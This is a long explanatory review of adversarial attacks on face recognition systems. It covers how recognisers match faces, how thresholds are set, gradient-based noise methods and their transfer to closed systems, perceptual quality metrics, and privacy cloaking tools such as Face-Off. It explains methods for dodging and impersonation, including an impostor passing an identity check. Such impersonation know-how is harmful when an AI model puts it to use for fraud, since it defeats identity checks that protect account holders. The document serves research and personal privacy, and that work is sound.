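# Adversarial noise on face photographs: why it looks bad, and the turn to makeup, editing and generative models

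## How face recognition matches photographs, and how added noise breaks the match

Face recognition software compares photographs by turning each face into a list of numbers and measuring how close the lists are. An adversarial face image is a photograph altered to make this comparison give the wrong result while still looking like a face to people. Researchers first made such images by adding faint noise to the pixels, a technique from work on object recognition that began in 2013. Noise strong enough to work on unfamiliar systems turned out to be visible, and the field has since moved towards makeup, edited features and faces redrawn by image generators.

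Face recognition software does one of two jobs. Verification compares a photograph with one stored photograph of the person someone claims to be. Its uses include border control, phone unlocking and mobile payments (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026, *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense*). Identification compares a photograph with a whole gallery of known people, who often don't know they are in it. Wenger, Shan and colleagues (2021) reported in *SoK* that the FBI's database covered nearly 200 million US residents, largely through driving-licence photographs, and that Clearview AI had collected over 3 billion images from public sources without asking the people in them.

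### From photograph to score

Either job starts with a face detector, commonly one of the neural networks MTCNN or RetinaFace. The detector draws a box around the face and estimates the positions of five landmarks: the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. If it finds no face, the process stops.

The software then aligns the face by rotating, scaling and shifting the picture until the five points lie as near as possible to their fixed places on a template, and cuts out a small square, commonly 112×112 pixels. This makes a tilted head in one photograph comparable with an upright one in another. Kilany and Mahfouz report that alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, an influential recognition network, from 98.87% to 99.63%, which removes about two thirds of its errors. Cropping also discards much of the photograph, so noise outside the crop never reaches the recognition network.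 On FFHQ, a collection of portraits often used for tests, Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, found that the crop covers 60.7% of the picture and shrinks a region about 199 pixels wide to 112.

The network turns the crop into an embedding, usually 512 numbers. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) describes one widely used way to train it. Each person in the training set gets a direction in a 512-dimensional space, and training moves the embeddings of that person's photographs towards it. ArcFace adds a fixed penalty to the angle between each embedding and its own person's direction, so the network has to group each person's photographs more tightly than it would need to just to tell the training faces apart. After training, the developers discard the directions and keep only the part of the network that computes embeddings, which they can use to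 compare people who were not in the training set.

Comparison is the simplest step. The usual score is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings a and b,

S = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Some papers use the squared distance between embeddings of length one instead, which equals 2 − 2S and so ranks every pair identically, only upside down. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026) gives an idea of how much disappears on the way: a surveillance scene of about 2 million pixel values shrinks to five landmarks, a crop of 12,544 pixels, 512 numbers and finally one score.

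### Where the threshold comes from

The system declares two faces to be the same person when their similarity is above a threshold. NIST, the US standards institute that tests face recognition algorithms, treats setting this threshold as a policy choice for the system's owner. Raising it keeps out more strangers but also turns away the right person more often, for example when they look older or more tired than in the stored photograph.

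To set the threshold from a false-accept rate, the system's owner scores every pair in a set of photographs of different people and picks the value that only that share of pairs exceeds. Parlayıcı and colleagues did this with 500 portraits, which form 500 × 499 / 2 = 124,750 pairs, so a false-accept rate of 1% puts the threshold where about 1,250 pairs score above it. On aligned crops, that threshold was 0.288 for MobileFace, a small recognition network, and 0.179, 0.271 and 0.467 for three others. Each network spreads its embeddings differently, so a score from one cannot be compared with another's threshold. The right threshold also depends on how the photographs are cropped, and Parlayıcı and colleagues found published work that reused thresholds where they no longer fit.

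A false match rate of 1% is a research convention, and it is lax for a border gate. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) used a threshold that let through 0.003% of different-person mugshot pairs, and the default in NIST's one-to-one test is now one false match in a million, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. At that setting, an algorithm from Iris ID, slightly better than the middle of the field, failed to match about 1.1% of genuine pairs of border photographs. Even at a strict threshold, the false match rate is only an average, and NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2017) notes that it varies with the ethnicity, age and sex of the people compared.

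Thresholds vary more outside such tests. *City Sentinel* (2026), a surveillance system, and *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026), which looks for missing people in crowds, both compare ArcFace embeddings by cosine similarity, but the first uses a threshold of 0.35 and the second 0.72. *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* chose its threshold using 200 pairs of photographs, on which it missed 19% of the true matches. Two hundred pairs are far too few to measure a low rate of false matches, and even a low rate produces many errors in a large gallery. At a rate of 1%, a search through 50,000 strangers would return about 500 wrong names. AWS's commercial service *CompareFaces* reports similarity as a percentage and by default returns only faces at 80% or above, though customers can change this threshold.

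### Dodging and impersonation

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a system has a threshold of 0.30, close to the MobileFace value. Two photographs of the same woman score 0.62, so the system matches them. Someone then alters one photograph and submits the altered copy. It scores only 0.21 against the other photograph, so the system treats the two as different people. This is called dodging, though Kilany and Mahfouz call it obfuscation and other authors call it evasion.

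Impersonation raises the score between photographs of two different people. The woman's photograph scores, say, 0.05 against a photograph of a man she has never met. If an alteration lifts that score to 0.41, the system accepts her as him. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) distinguishes dodging, which only has to avoid a match, from impersonation, which has to produce a match with a specific person. *RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of attacks on face recognition, describes impersonation as generally harder. This is probably because almost any direction leads away from one's own embedding, while few lead towards a particular stranger's.

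Success at impersonation or dodging does not guarantee success at the other. With a threshold of 0.30, the altered photograph might score 0.41 against the man and 0.45 against the woman herself, and so match both. Parlayıcı and colleagues cite a finding by Zhou and colleagues that a successful impersonation on closed systems does not guarantee a successful dodge. Raising the threshold to 0.50 would defeat this impersonation but make dodging easier, because a score of 0.45 against oneself would no longer count as a match. A success rate, the share of altered photographs that achieve the aim, therefore has little meaning unless the threshold is also given.

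Two kinds of people want such alterations. The first posts photographs of herself and does not want a company to index them, so she needs dodging. She seldom knows which software will process the pictures or how it will crop them, and she cannot change a photograph once somebody has copied it. A gallery may also hold several pictures of her, perhaps some posted by friends, and one match is enough to identify her. Above all, she has to like the result. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Facial Image Privacy Preservation in Cloud-Based Services*, describe this as a balance between privacy and utility, meaning that the image keeps its visual quality and remains usable.

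The other is an impostor facing an identity check, who usually needs to impersonate one particular account holder or document holder. The impostor's photograph doesn't have to be flattering or even still look like its original, but it has to look like a genuine photograph to any clerk who inspects it. AWS advises customers to send results to a human reviewer when a decision affects someone's rights or access to services. A low false-accept rate also makes impersonation harder, and the owner of an identity check has good reason to set it low.

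### Adding noise within a budget

Write x for the original photograph as a list of pixel values, and δ for a list of the same length holding the change to each value. The altered photograph is x + δ. The additive problem is then to choose δ so that

- for dodging, the embedding of x + δ lies as far as possible from that of a reference photograph of the same person;
- for impersonation, it lies as near as possible to that of a photograph of the chosen target;
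- in both cases |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

The number ε is the budget. Digital photographs usually store brightness in steps from 0 to 255 for each of red, green and blue, so a budget of 16/255 lets each value move up or down by at most 16 steps. The limit applies to each value separately, so δ can change all of them at once.

That last point explains why small changes can have a large effect. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, consider a single weighted sum of pixel values, the basic operation inside a neural network. If each of n values changes by ε in the direction that increases the sum, the sum shifts by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. The shift therefore grows with the number of values, even though each changes by only ε. A 112×112 colour crop has 37,632 values. Random noise of the same strength has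 far less effect because its changes mostly cancel out. If the weights are similar in size, it typically shifts the sum about 194 (√37,632) times less. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply.

In a real network, the weights that matter differ from photograph to photograph, and the gradient supplies them. It has one entry per pixel value, which gives the rate at which the distance between the two embeddings changes when that value rises slightly. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues computes the gradient once and keeps only the sign of each entry. For dodging, it raises a value by the full ε if raising it increases the distance, and lowers it by ε otherwise. For impersonation, it does the reverse.

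The gradient becomes less reliable farther from the point where it was computed, so a single large step can be poorly aimed. Iterative versions such as I-FGSM take many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and keeping every pixel value within ε of the original. The resulting noise works much better against the network it was computed on, but tends not to work against others. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, compared this problem to overfitting and proposed adding momentum, in a method called MI-FGSM. It keeps a running total of past gradients, in which older ones gradually fade, and moves each pixel value by the sign of the total. The total mostly reflects directions that persist from step to step, since those that keep flipping cancel out.

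### Systems the maker cannot inspect

All of these methods need the gradient, and computing it requires the network's architecture and learned parameters. Having both is called white-box access. In the black-box case the target is closed, as a commercial service or a police database normally is. The common workaround is to compute δ on a surrogate, a model the maker can inspect, and hope that the same δ also works on the closed one. When it does, the change has transferred. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) distinguishes this from query-based attacks, which adjust the image based on the target's outputs. Pure transfer uses no queries.

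Dong and colleagues measured how much less effective noise is against networks it wasn't computed on. They computed noise on one image classifier, Inception v3, and counted how often it also misled others. These networks sorted everyday photographs into object categories and were not face recognisers.

| Method | Inception v3 (the surrogate) | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 | Inception v3 with hardened training |
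|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 25.3% | 11.3% |
| I-FGSM | 100% | 22.8% | 16.2% | 7.5% |
| MI-FGSM | 100% | 48.8% | 35.6% | 15.1% |

I-FGSM fools its surrogate network more often than the single-step attack does, but it fools every other network less often. Adding momentum roughly doubles I-FGSM's success rate on the other networks without lowering it on the surrogate, though the attack still fails more than half the time on each unseen network. The hardened network, which had been trained partly on adversarial images, resisted all three attacks.

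Dong and colleagues argue that noise transfers because different networks trained for the same task learn similar boundaries between categories. This suggests computing δ on several surrogates at once, since noise that misleads all of them is more likely to exploit something they share. Face researchers have adopted the idea. *DiffAttack* (2026), for example, assumes full access to a group of surrogate recognisers and none to the final target. Parlayıcı and colleagues use the field's standard test, in which each of four recognisers takes a turn as the target while the other three serve as surrogates. Another way to improve transfer is to raise ε, but the noise then begins to show.

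### Four scores for how an altered photograph looks

Researchers rarely ask people to judge every image, so they rely on formulas. Three common ones compare an altered photograph with its own original.

PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, starts from the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between corresponding pixel values. For values from 0 to 255,

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / MSE),

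in decibels, and higher is closer. If every value changes by exactly 8 steps, the MSE is 64 and the PSNR about 30.1 dB; at 16 steps it falls to 24.0 dB. Since FGSM pushes nearly every value to its limit, the budget almost fixes the PSNR in advance. The score takes no account of how the changes are arranged. Brightening a whole portrait by 16 steps and speckling it with random changes of plus or minus 16 steps both give 24.0 dB, although the first looks like a different exposure and the second like grit on the skin.

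SSIM, the structural similarity index, was designed to detect that difference. It slides a small window over both images, compares the average brightness, the contrast and the pattern of light and dark inside it, then averages the results. Identical images score 1. Chen and colleagues describe it as close to human vision and sensitive to local changes of structure.

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) replaces hand-written rules with a neural network trained on ordinary photographs. The network processes both images, and the score is a weighted sum of the differences between the internal features it computes for each. A lower score means the images are more similar. Its designers fitted the weights to people's judgments of which of two distorted images looked closer to an original.

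FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares two sets of images, typically a few thousand altered faces and a few thousand real ones. An Inception network turns every image into a list of features. For each set, researchers compute the mean μ of those features and their covariance Σ, a table of how the features vary together, and then the distance

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where Tr adds up the diagonal of the table. Lower means that the two sets have more similar statistics. No photograph is paired with its original at any point, so a method could earn an excellent FID by replacing every sitter with a convincing stranger. An impostor might not mind, but a person choosing a picture for her own profile would.

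## Why noise that fools unseen systems shows on a face, 2013–2019

For several years most researchers took it for granted that a change within a small budget is invisible. Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, trace the subject to 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues showed that slight changes to a photograph could make a neural network misclassify it. Later papers needed a way to measure "slight", and most used a pixel norm, which sums up the whole change δ in one number:

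‖δ‖ₚ = (Σ |δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p).

With p = 1, the p-norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes, and with p = 2 it is the square root of the sum of their squares. As p grows, the largest change dominates, so the ∞-norm is the largest change to any pixel value. The budget ε limits the ∞-norm.

Sen, Zhu and colleagues surveyed 32 papers for *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) and found that 27 of them, each with over 100 citations, built their attacks on pixel norms. About a fifth of the 27 assumed without evidence that norms match human perception, half used norms because earlier papers had done so, and the rest gave no reason. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar called it unfounded to assume that norms match perception, since two images can be close in a norm and look different, or far apart and look the same.

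### Noise for a recogniser open to inspection

On faces, the assumption held up well as long as the person making the noise could inspect the recogniser. Yang and colleagues had white-box access to 15 recognisers and searched for the smallest budget that would change the recogniser's decision on each pair of photographs. With an iterative attack of the I-FGSM kind, the median budget was between 1.1 and 1.8 brightness steps for dodging and between 0.8 and 1.4 for impersonation, depending on the recogniser. A saved photograph holds only whole steps, so in practice the attack changes values by one or two steps out of 255, which keeps the PSNR above 42 dB.

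Impersonation needed a smaller noise budget than evading recognition on 14 of the 15 recognisers, even though the benchmark describes it as harder. This is probably because strangers' scores start nearer the threshold. In the previous section's made-up example, the woman's score had to rise from 0.05 to 0.30 for her to pass as the man, but fall from 0.62 to 0.30 for her to stop matching herself. When the attacker has the exact gradient, the smaller change in score is easier to make.

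To test when people notice changes to a photograph, Sen and colleagues recruited 68 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and showed them photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat. Each press of the right arrow key made a change to the photograph slightly stronger, and the left arrow key undid it. Participants submitted the picture as soon as they noticed a difference from the original. In four of the 34 trials, the picture suddenly became very noisy at the twentieth press. The researchers excluded participants who failed to stop close to that point, leaving 42.

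Some of the changes were real adversarial noise, which Sen and colleagues computed against the image classifier Inception v3 and scaled up with each press. On the panda, the median participant noticed FGSM noise when the changes to the picture's 268,203 values averaged about 4 steps. On the macaw, noise from PGD, a close relative of I-FGSM, became noticeable at about 2 steps (the root mean square of the changes). White-box noise of one or two steps on a face is therefore near or below the level that attentive people notice in animal photographs, even when they can flip back to the original.

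### Transfer needs a larger budget

Against a closed system, the noise has to be computed on a surrogate, and face recognisers make poor surrogates for one another. Yang and colleagues mapped the image regions that different networks rely on. Ordinary image classifiers tend to rely on similar regions of a photograph, but face recognisers relied on different regions even of the same photograph, so noise aimed at the regions that matter to one recogniser can miss those that matter to another. Yang and colleagues reduced the problem by blanking out four small squares around randomly chosen landmarks, such as an eye or a corner of the mouth, at every iteration. This made the gradient draw on the rest of the face as well, and the noise transferred better than noise from FGSM, I-FGSM or MI-FGSM. Noise also transferred more easily between recognisers with similar architectures. In all these tests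 they set the noise budget at 8 steps, five or six times the usual white-box minimum.

Eight steps is a small budget for an ordinary transfer attack. Parlayıcı and colleagues ran MI-FGSM at different budgets on 300 FFHQ portraits, with 50 iterations per image, and measured how often the noise achieved dodging on a recogniser that had not been used to compute it. They used the rotation of four recognisers described in the previous section, with thresholds at a false-accept rate of 1%. They ran the test in 2026, but the attack dates from 2017 and the recognisers from 2016 to 2019, so the results describe what researchers faced at the end of that period.

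| Budget ε (steps out of 255) | Dodging success on unseen recognisers | Lowest PSNR the budget permits |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.2% | 30.1 dB |
| 12 | 25.2% | 26.5 dB |
| 16 | 59.6% | 24.0 dB |
| 21 | 84.5% | 21.7 dB |
| 26 | 93.2% | 19.8 dB |
| 32 | 96.3% | 18.0 dB |

The last column gives the lowest PSNR possible within the budget, 20 × log₁₀(255/ε), which occurs when every value changes by the full ε. Iterative noise leaves many values short of ε. On 1,000 portraits with ε at 16 steps, Parlayıcı and colleagues measured a PSNR of 26.2 dB, about 2 dB above the minimum, and an SSIM of 0.641. That PSNR corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 12.5 steps, three to six times the level at which participants in Sen and colleagues' study noticed adversarial noise in the panda and the macaw.

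Success climbs steeply in the middle of the table because an attempt counts as a success only if the score falls below the threshold. A budget of 8 lowers the scores too, but seldom far enough. Once many photographs sit just above the threshold, a slightly larger budget pushes a large share of them under it. Going from 26 to 32 steps adds only 3 percentage points of success and lowers quality by nearly 2 dB. Dodging more than half the time with this attack takes about 16 steps, roughly ten times the white-box minimum.

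The link between budget and transfer is well tested, though the exact figures come from one attack on one collection of portraits. Better optimisation improves transfer at the same budget. In a matched run at 16 steps, a variant called DI-FGSM, which randomly rescales the image at each step of the computation, reached 75.1%, compared with 60.2% for MI-FGSM. However, Parlayıcı and colleagues obtained the rates in the table by feeding the whole photograph to the recogniser, which overstates the noise's effectiveness because a working system aligns and crops the face first.

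Attackers need a larger budget to fool hardened recognisers, even when they can inspect them. Yang and colleagues trained six recognisers on adversarial faces with a budget of 8 steps. Dodging them then took a median of about 10 steps, compared with fewer than 2 for ordinary recognisers. The training also lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs to between 85% and 91%, while the ordinary recognisers scored at least 98%. Göpfert and colleagues argue that defences for image classifiers in general also force attackers to make larger changes, which leave visible traces.

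Noise for closed systems usually has to be strong, but an attacker who can query the system can use weaker noise and needs no surrogate. The attack in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2019) uses only the recogniser's yes-or-no answers. For impersonation, it starts from a photograph of the target, which the system accepts, and gradually moves towards the attacker's own photograph while the answer stays yes. After 100,000 queries against the CosFace recogniser, the remaining distortion was about a third smaller than that of white-box PGD noise. So a closed recogniser can be just as sensitive to tiny changes as an open one, and transfer attacks need stronger noise because the attacker doesn't know which tiny change to make. However, a person posting holiday pictures can't query a police gallery 100,000 times, and the owner of an identity check could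 limit the number of attempts.

### Smooth skin hides little

The same noise is easier to see in some parts of a picture than in others. One cause is masking, in which a pattern becomes harder to see on top of another pattern that resembles it. *A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision* illustrates this with patches of noise on noisy backgrounds. A patch appears fainter to a human observer as the background texture gets stronger.

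The effect can be large. In *Influence of Spatial and Chromatic Noise on Luminance Discrimination*, participants had to detect a difference in brightness in a plain stimulus or in a mosaic with irregular variation of its own. In the mosaic, the difference typically had to be about 15 times larger before they could see it. In photographs, local content also matters. Participants in *Image content is more important than Bouma's Law for scene metamers* looked for small patches of artificial texture blended into pictures, six degrees from the centre of their gaze. How easily they detected a patch depended on whether the surrounding region was texture-like.

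*GreedyFool* (2020) applies this to adversarial noise by measuring the texture around each pixel as the standard deviation of the values in a 3×3 window. As a made-up example, suppose neighbouring values in a portrait have a standard deviation of 3 steps on a well-lit cheek and 30 in curly hair. Noise that randomly raises or lowers each value by 16 steps has a standard deviation of 16, and the standard deviations of independent variations combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. On the cheek the result is √(3² + 16²) ≈ 16.3, more than five times the original variation. In the hair it is √(30² + 16²) = 34, an increase of 13%. The noise therefore gives the cheek a new texture but makes the hair look only slightly rougher. *GreedyFool* demonstrates the contrast by changing small squares by 100 steps in smooth and textured parts of the same picture, but this is a visual illustration,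 with no count of what viewers noticed.

Göpfert and colleagues made two adversarial versions of each of 80 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday pictures sorted into categories. They attacked Inception v3 with white-box access. One version came from an ordinary iterative attack that spread its changes over the whole picture. The other changed only pixels in areas of high local complexity, measured by the entropy of the grey values around each pixel. Both versions had to make the classifier at least 99% certain of the same wrong category, so the confined attack, which had fewer pixels to work with, had to change each of them more.

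Each of 35 participants then saw 240 pairs of pictures, each pair for five seconds, and judged whether the two pictures were identical. Each pair contained the original and either an exact copy or one of the altered versions. On average, participants called the evenly altered pictures identical less than half the time and the pictures with hidden changes more than half the time. The difference was 2.29 standard deviations, which is very large for a study of this kind. Göpfert and colleagues concluded that viewers do not perceive the hidden changes as differences, but their data do not fully support this, because participants still called those pictures identical significantly less often than exact copies. The researchers also note that some traces remain around pronounced edges.

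The study shows that concentrating noise in complex regions makes it harder to see, even at a higher strength per pixel, but it did not use faces. Lau, Liu and Chellappa (2023) extend the argument to faces in *Attribute-Guided Encryption with Facial Texture Masking*. They write that noise is easier to see in face images than in others, because faces consist largely of smooth regions, and that it is barely noticeable in hair. They state both as observations and did not test either one separately with viewers. The evidence on masking makes the claim about skin plausible, but for human faces it remains an extrapolation.

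Lau and colleagues also show why hiding the noise in the hair doesn't solve the problem. They subtracted a blurred copy from each portrait to find its fine detail, and allowed noise of up to 16 steps only there. They then measured impersonation on MobileFace at a false-accept rate of 1%. Unaltered photographs passed as the target 12.7% of the time. Noise in textured areas anywhere in the picture raised this to 38.9%, but noise in textured areas of the hair raised it only to 18.1%. Restricting the noise to the hair kept the pictures closer to the originals, lowering the FID from 1.33 to 0.19, where 0 would mean no difference. But it made the attack weaker, because recognisers draw most of their information from the area around the eyes and nose, and alignment crops away much of the hair.

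*Imperceptible Face Forgery Attack via Adversarial Semantic Mask* (2024) gives the masking argument only indirect support. It compared noise on different facial regions, but its target was software that detects forged faces rather than software that recognises people. Among single regions, noise on the skin or the eyes worked best. Noise on the skin also lowered picture quality, and the researchers settled on the eyes, nose and eyebrows together. They attributed the loss of quality to the skin's large area rather than its smoothness, and they measured quality with formulas rather than by asking viewers.

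Another option is to keep the noise on the skin but make it as smooth as the skin. *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (2019) proposed this for photographs in general. The change varies gently where the picture is flat, but may be noisy in textured areas and sharp across edges. The paper argues that because natural pictures are locally smooth, magnifying a single image can expose the noise from popular attacks, even without the original for comparison.

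### Noise computed on a small crop grows with the face

Recognisers work on a crop of 112×112 pixels, but people look at the whole photograph. One way to add noise to the photograph is to compute it on the crop, enlarge it to the size of the face, and paste it there. Parlayıcı and colleagues report that TIP-IM, a 2021 method for protecting posted photographs, works this way.

If the face region in the photograph is 600 pixels wide, each pixel of the 112-pixel-wide crop covers a patch 600 / 112 ≈ 5.4 pixels wide, or about 29 pixels in area. Enlarging the noise usually blends neighbouring values, so the patches have soft edges and look more like blotches than fine grain. At 1,000 pixels, a width phone cameras easily produce for a close portrait, each patch would be about 9 pixels wide.

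How visible the noise is depends on the size of the face on the screen. On an ordinary desktop monitor, where a pixel is about a quarter of a millimetre wide, the 600-pixel face measures about 16 cm across and each patch about 1.4 mm. Alternating light and dark patches then repeat every 2.8 mm. From 60 cm away, this is nearly 4 cycles per degree of the visual field, whereas noise that alternates from one screen pixel to the next has about 20. People see faint patterns best at a few cycles per degree and much less well at 20, so enlargement makes the noise easier to see. In a thumbnail 1.5 cm wide, the same patches would measure about 0.13 mm and probably go unnoticed.

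Computing the noise at full resolution doesn't prevent patches. The recognition software still shrinks the face to 112 pixels, and if it does so by averaging, about 29 pixels of the photograph merge into one. Independent changes of plus or minus 16 steps mostly cancel out, leaving a change of about 3 steps. For the average to change by 16 steps, all 29 pixels have to change by 16 steps in the same direction, which produces a patch.

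PSNR does not capture any of this because it does not depend on how the changes are arranged. The argument about enlargement is based on arithmetic and general knowledge of eyesight. None of the experiments described here tested it by showing viewers the same noise on a face at several grain sizes.

### What a pixel norm leaves out

A norm gives every pixel the same weight, and Sen and colleagues tested whether people do too. Besides adversarial noise, they showed participants artificial changes that moved a chosen set of s values by the same number of steps, a. The p-norm of such a change is a × s^(1/p), so two changes that affect equally many values have the same size in every p-norm when a is the same. If any p-norm described human perception, people would notice both changes at the same a. The design therefore tests all the p-norms at once, without requiring a known threshold of visibility.

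| Photograph | Change | Values changed | Median steps before participants noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Red in randomly scattered pixels | 288 | 62 |
| Cat | Red in pixels around the eyes | 288 | 37 |
| Panda | Red in randomly scattered pixels | 288 | 57.5 |
| Panda | All three colours in scattered pixels | 288 | 31 |
| Panda | All colours in a central square | 30,603 | 6 |
| Panda | All colours in the whole picture | 268,203 | 9.5 |

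Participants noticed changes around the cat's eyes much sooner than the same number of changes scattered over the picture. They were also more sensitive when all three colours of a pixel changed together. The panda result in the last two rows is the hardest to reconcile with a norm, because changes to the whole picture were harder to notice than changes to a square in the middle, although the whole picture contains nearly nine times as many changed values. Sen and colleagues suggest that the square's edge stood out against the black and white fur. All three differences were statistically significant, and Sen and colleagues rejected every p-norm as a description of what people notice.

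For the macaw image, participants noticed a shift of the whole picture when the root-mean-square change reached about 8.5 steps, which is a PSNR of 29.5 dB. They noticed PGD noise at about 2 steps, or 42 dB. Two pictures that people found equally close to the original can therefore differ by more than 12 dB, with the smoothly changed one scoring lower.

More elaborate measures also failed. SSIM and the distance between features in the last hidden layer of Inception v3 both varied widely across panda pictures that participants had found equally altered. Of all the measures, the 3-norm came closest to matching the participants' judgments, but its values still varied a lot.

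The rejection of network features seems to conflict with the case for LPIPS, which also compares features inside a network. For *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi collected about 14,000 judgements of 2,800 pairs of pictures, covering seven kinds of attack at three strengths each. Participants saw one picture for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, then the other picture, and judged whether the two were the same. They called only 4.1% of identical pairs different, so they weren't just guessing. LPIPS distances based on AlexNet, an early image classifier, correlated at 0.94 with how often participants noticed an attack. Even a network with random weights did better than the 2-norm.

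The two results are compatible. Laidlaw and colleagues compared features from every layer, position by position, while Sen and colleagues used only the last hidden layer, where a network has discarded most of the information about where things are. The correlation of 0.94 also relates averages for whole groups of pictures, so it is weaker evidence about any single photograph. On balance, LPIPS looks like the better guide to visible noise, but the evidence for it also comes from photographs of everyday objects and animals.

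In all of these experiments, people could compare the altered picture with its original. Sen and colleagues list this as a limitation of their design, since someone scrolling past a portrait sees only one picture, which should make slight noise easier to miss. But the cat's eyes hint at a problem specific to portraits. Viewers probably look at the eyes first, and recognisers rely heavily on the same area, so noise that affects the software is likely to fall where people look most closely. Whether human eyes produce an effect as strong as a cat's is still a guess, because no photograph in the study showed a person.

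People can judge how much an altered picture resembles the original, which removes the need for a norm. Salamati and colleagues had a participant pick the candidates that looked most like the original, used those to generate the next batch, and found pictures that misled a classifier after about ten questions. They worked with handwritten digits, tiny photographs and road signs, and the method would be laborious for a high-resolution portrait.

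The deeper limitation is that a norm measures only how far an image is from one particular photograph, not whether it could be a photograph of a face. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, points out that rotating or shifting a picture slightly produces a large norm although people barely notice the change. Makeup is a similar case. If a darker lipstick changes 2% of the values in a portrait by 60 steps each, a search limited to 16 steps per value could never find it. Speckling the whole portrait by plus or minus 16 steps stays within that limit, yet its PSNR is lower than the lipstick's (24.0 dB against 29.6 dB), and only the lipstick is something a person might have worn for the picture.

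## Photo-cloaking tools and their first users, 2018–2022

From 2018, researchers built tools that let people add adversarial noise to their own photographs before posting them, including Face-Off, Fawkes, TIP-IM and LowKey. All four compute the noise on surrogate face-recognition models, so it has to be strong and tends to be visible. Face-Off leaves the strength of the noise adjustable. The other three add a term or a limit to the computation that is meant to keep the photograph looking natural.

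The tools also differ in which photograph they alter. Face-Off and TIP-IM alter the probe, the new picture to be identified, such as one uploaded to a social network with automatic tagging. Fawkes and LowKey alter the pictures that end up in the gallery, such as profile photographs that a company copies along with the name. An unaltered picture from a street camera is then meant to fail to match them. The similarity score is the same whichever photograph carries the noise, but a gallery picture must keep failing to match for as long as the company stores it.

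### Amplified noise against commercial services

*Face-Off* (Chandrasekaran, Gao and colleagues, 2020) describes software that sits between a user and a social network. It finds the face in a photograph, shrinks it to the input size of a surrogate face-recognition model, and computes noise that moves the face's embedding away from the user's other pictures and towards those of a chosen person. It then enlarges the noise δ and adds it to the original image x, optionally multiplied by an amplification factor α, so that the result is x + α·δ.

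Amplification costs almost nothing. Computing the noise took between 6 seconds and 6 minutes on a server with three graphics processors, but multiplying it is nearly instant. The researchers also gave an argument for why amplified noise should transfer. Let f be the surrogate and g the closed recogniser, and let r be the amount by which the noise increases the distance between a photograph's embedding and the centre of the same person's other embeddings. Suppose that f and g always place an image within a distance ω of each other. The distance from image to centre can then differ between the two by at most 2ω. Since r is the difference between two such distances, it can differ by at most 4ω:

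r(g) ≥ r(f) − 4ω.

Amplification increases r(f), and once r(f) exceeds 4ω, the photograph must also move away from its owner on the closed recogniser. This argument assumes that different networks place a face at about the same point, which is doubtful because separately trained networks have no reason to do so. Two of the networks in the study produce embeddings of different lengths, 128 and 512 numbers. The measured distance is better evidence, since its average over five photographs grew with α on both of those networks.

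In August 2018 Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried the noise on three commercial services: Microsoft's Azure Face, Amazon's Rekognition and China's Face++. They altered pictures of the actor Matt Damon to resemble Leonardo DiCaprio in the embedding, and counted a match as broken when the service's confidence that both photographs showed Damon fell below 0.5. With noise from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest effective change, matches began to break at a 2-norm of about 4.5 for Rekognition, 6 for Azure and 12 for Face++. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the norm covers the surrogate's 112×96 crop, these norms correspond to root-mean-square changes of roughly 6, 9 and 17 steps out of 255. All three exceed the 2 to 4 steps at which participants in the study by Sen and colleagues noticed adversarial noise in animal photographs.

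Two years later the researchers submitted the same pictures again. The noise still worked on all three services, to varying degrees, and they concluded that the companies had not added defences. One pair of faces is weak evidence for that, but a defence would also have made the services less accurate on unaltered photographs. When the researchers trained a recogniser partly on adversarial images, its accuracy at naming people in unaltered photographs from one collection fell from 60.1% to 48.2%, while its accuracy on adversarial photographs rose only from 41.5% to 48.6%. They also reported, without figures, that even strongly amplified noise failed to transfer for some people, including members of minorities. They suspected bias in the data used to build the recognisers.

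### Which photographs people would post

The researchers then asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk whether they would upload the resulting photos. Of the participants, 167 rated portraits and 163 rated a scene in which the face was small. Each saw 20 pictures with α between 1.4 and 2.4 and rated, among other things, the statement "I have no problem in uploading this photo to social media".

Only about 40% of the portrait group had no problem uploading at least one of the altered portraits, and reluctance grew with α. In the other group, most participants were willing to upload the scene at every strength up to 2.2. One of them saw no difference between the pictures and wondered whether the researchers were showing the same one each time. The difference between portraits and scenes was statistically significant at every strength.

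Privacy-conscious participants were somewhat more willing than the rest to post a noisy portrait. The researchers classed people as privacy-conscious if they agreed with all four statements in a privacy questionnaire, as roughly three quarters of both groups did.

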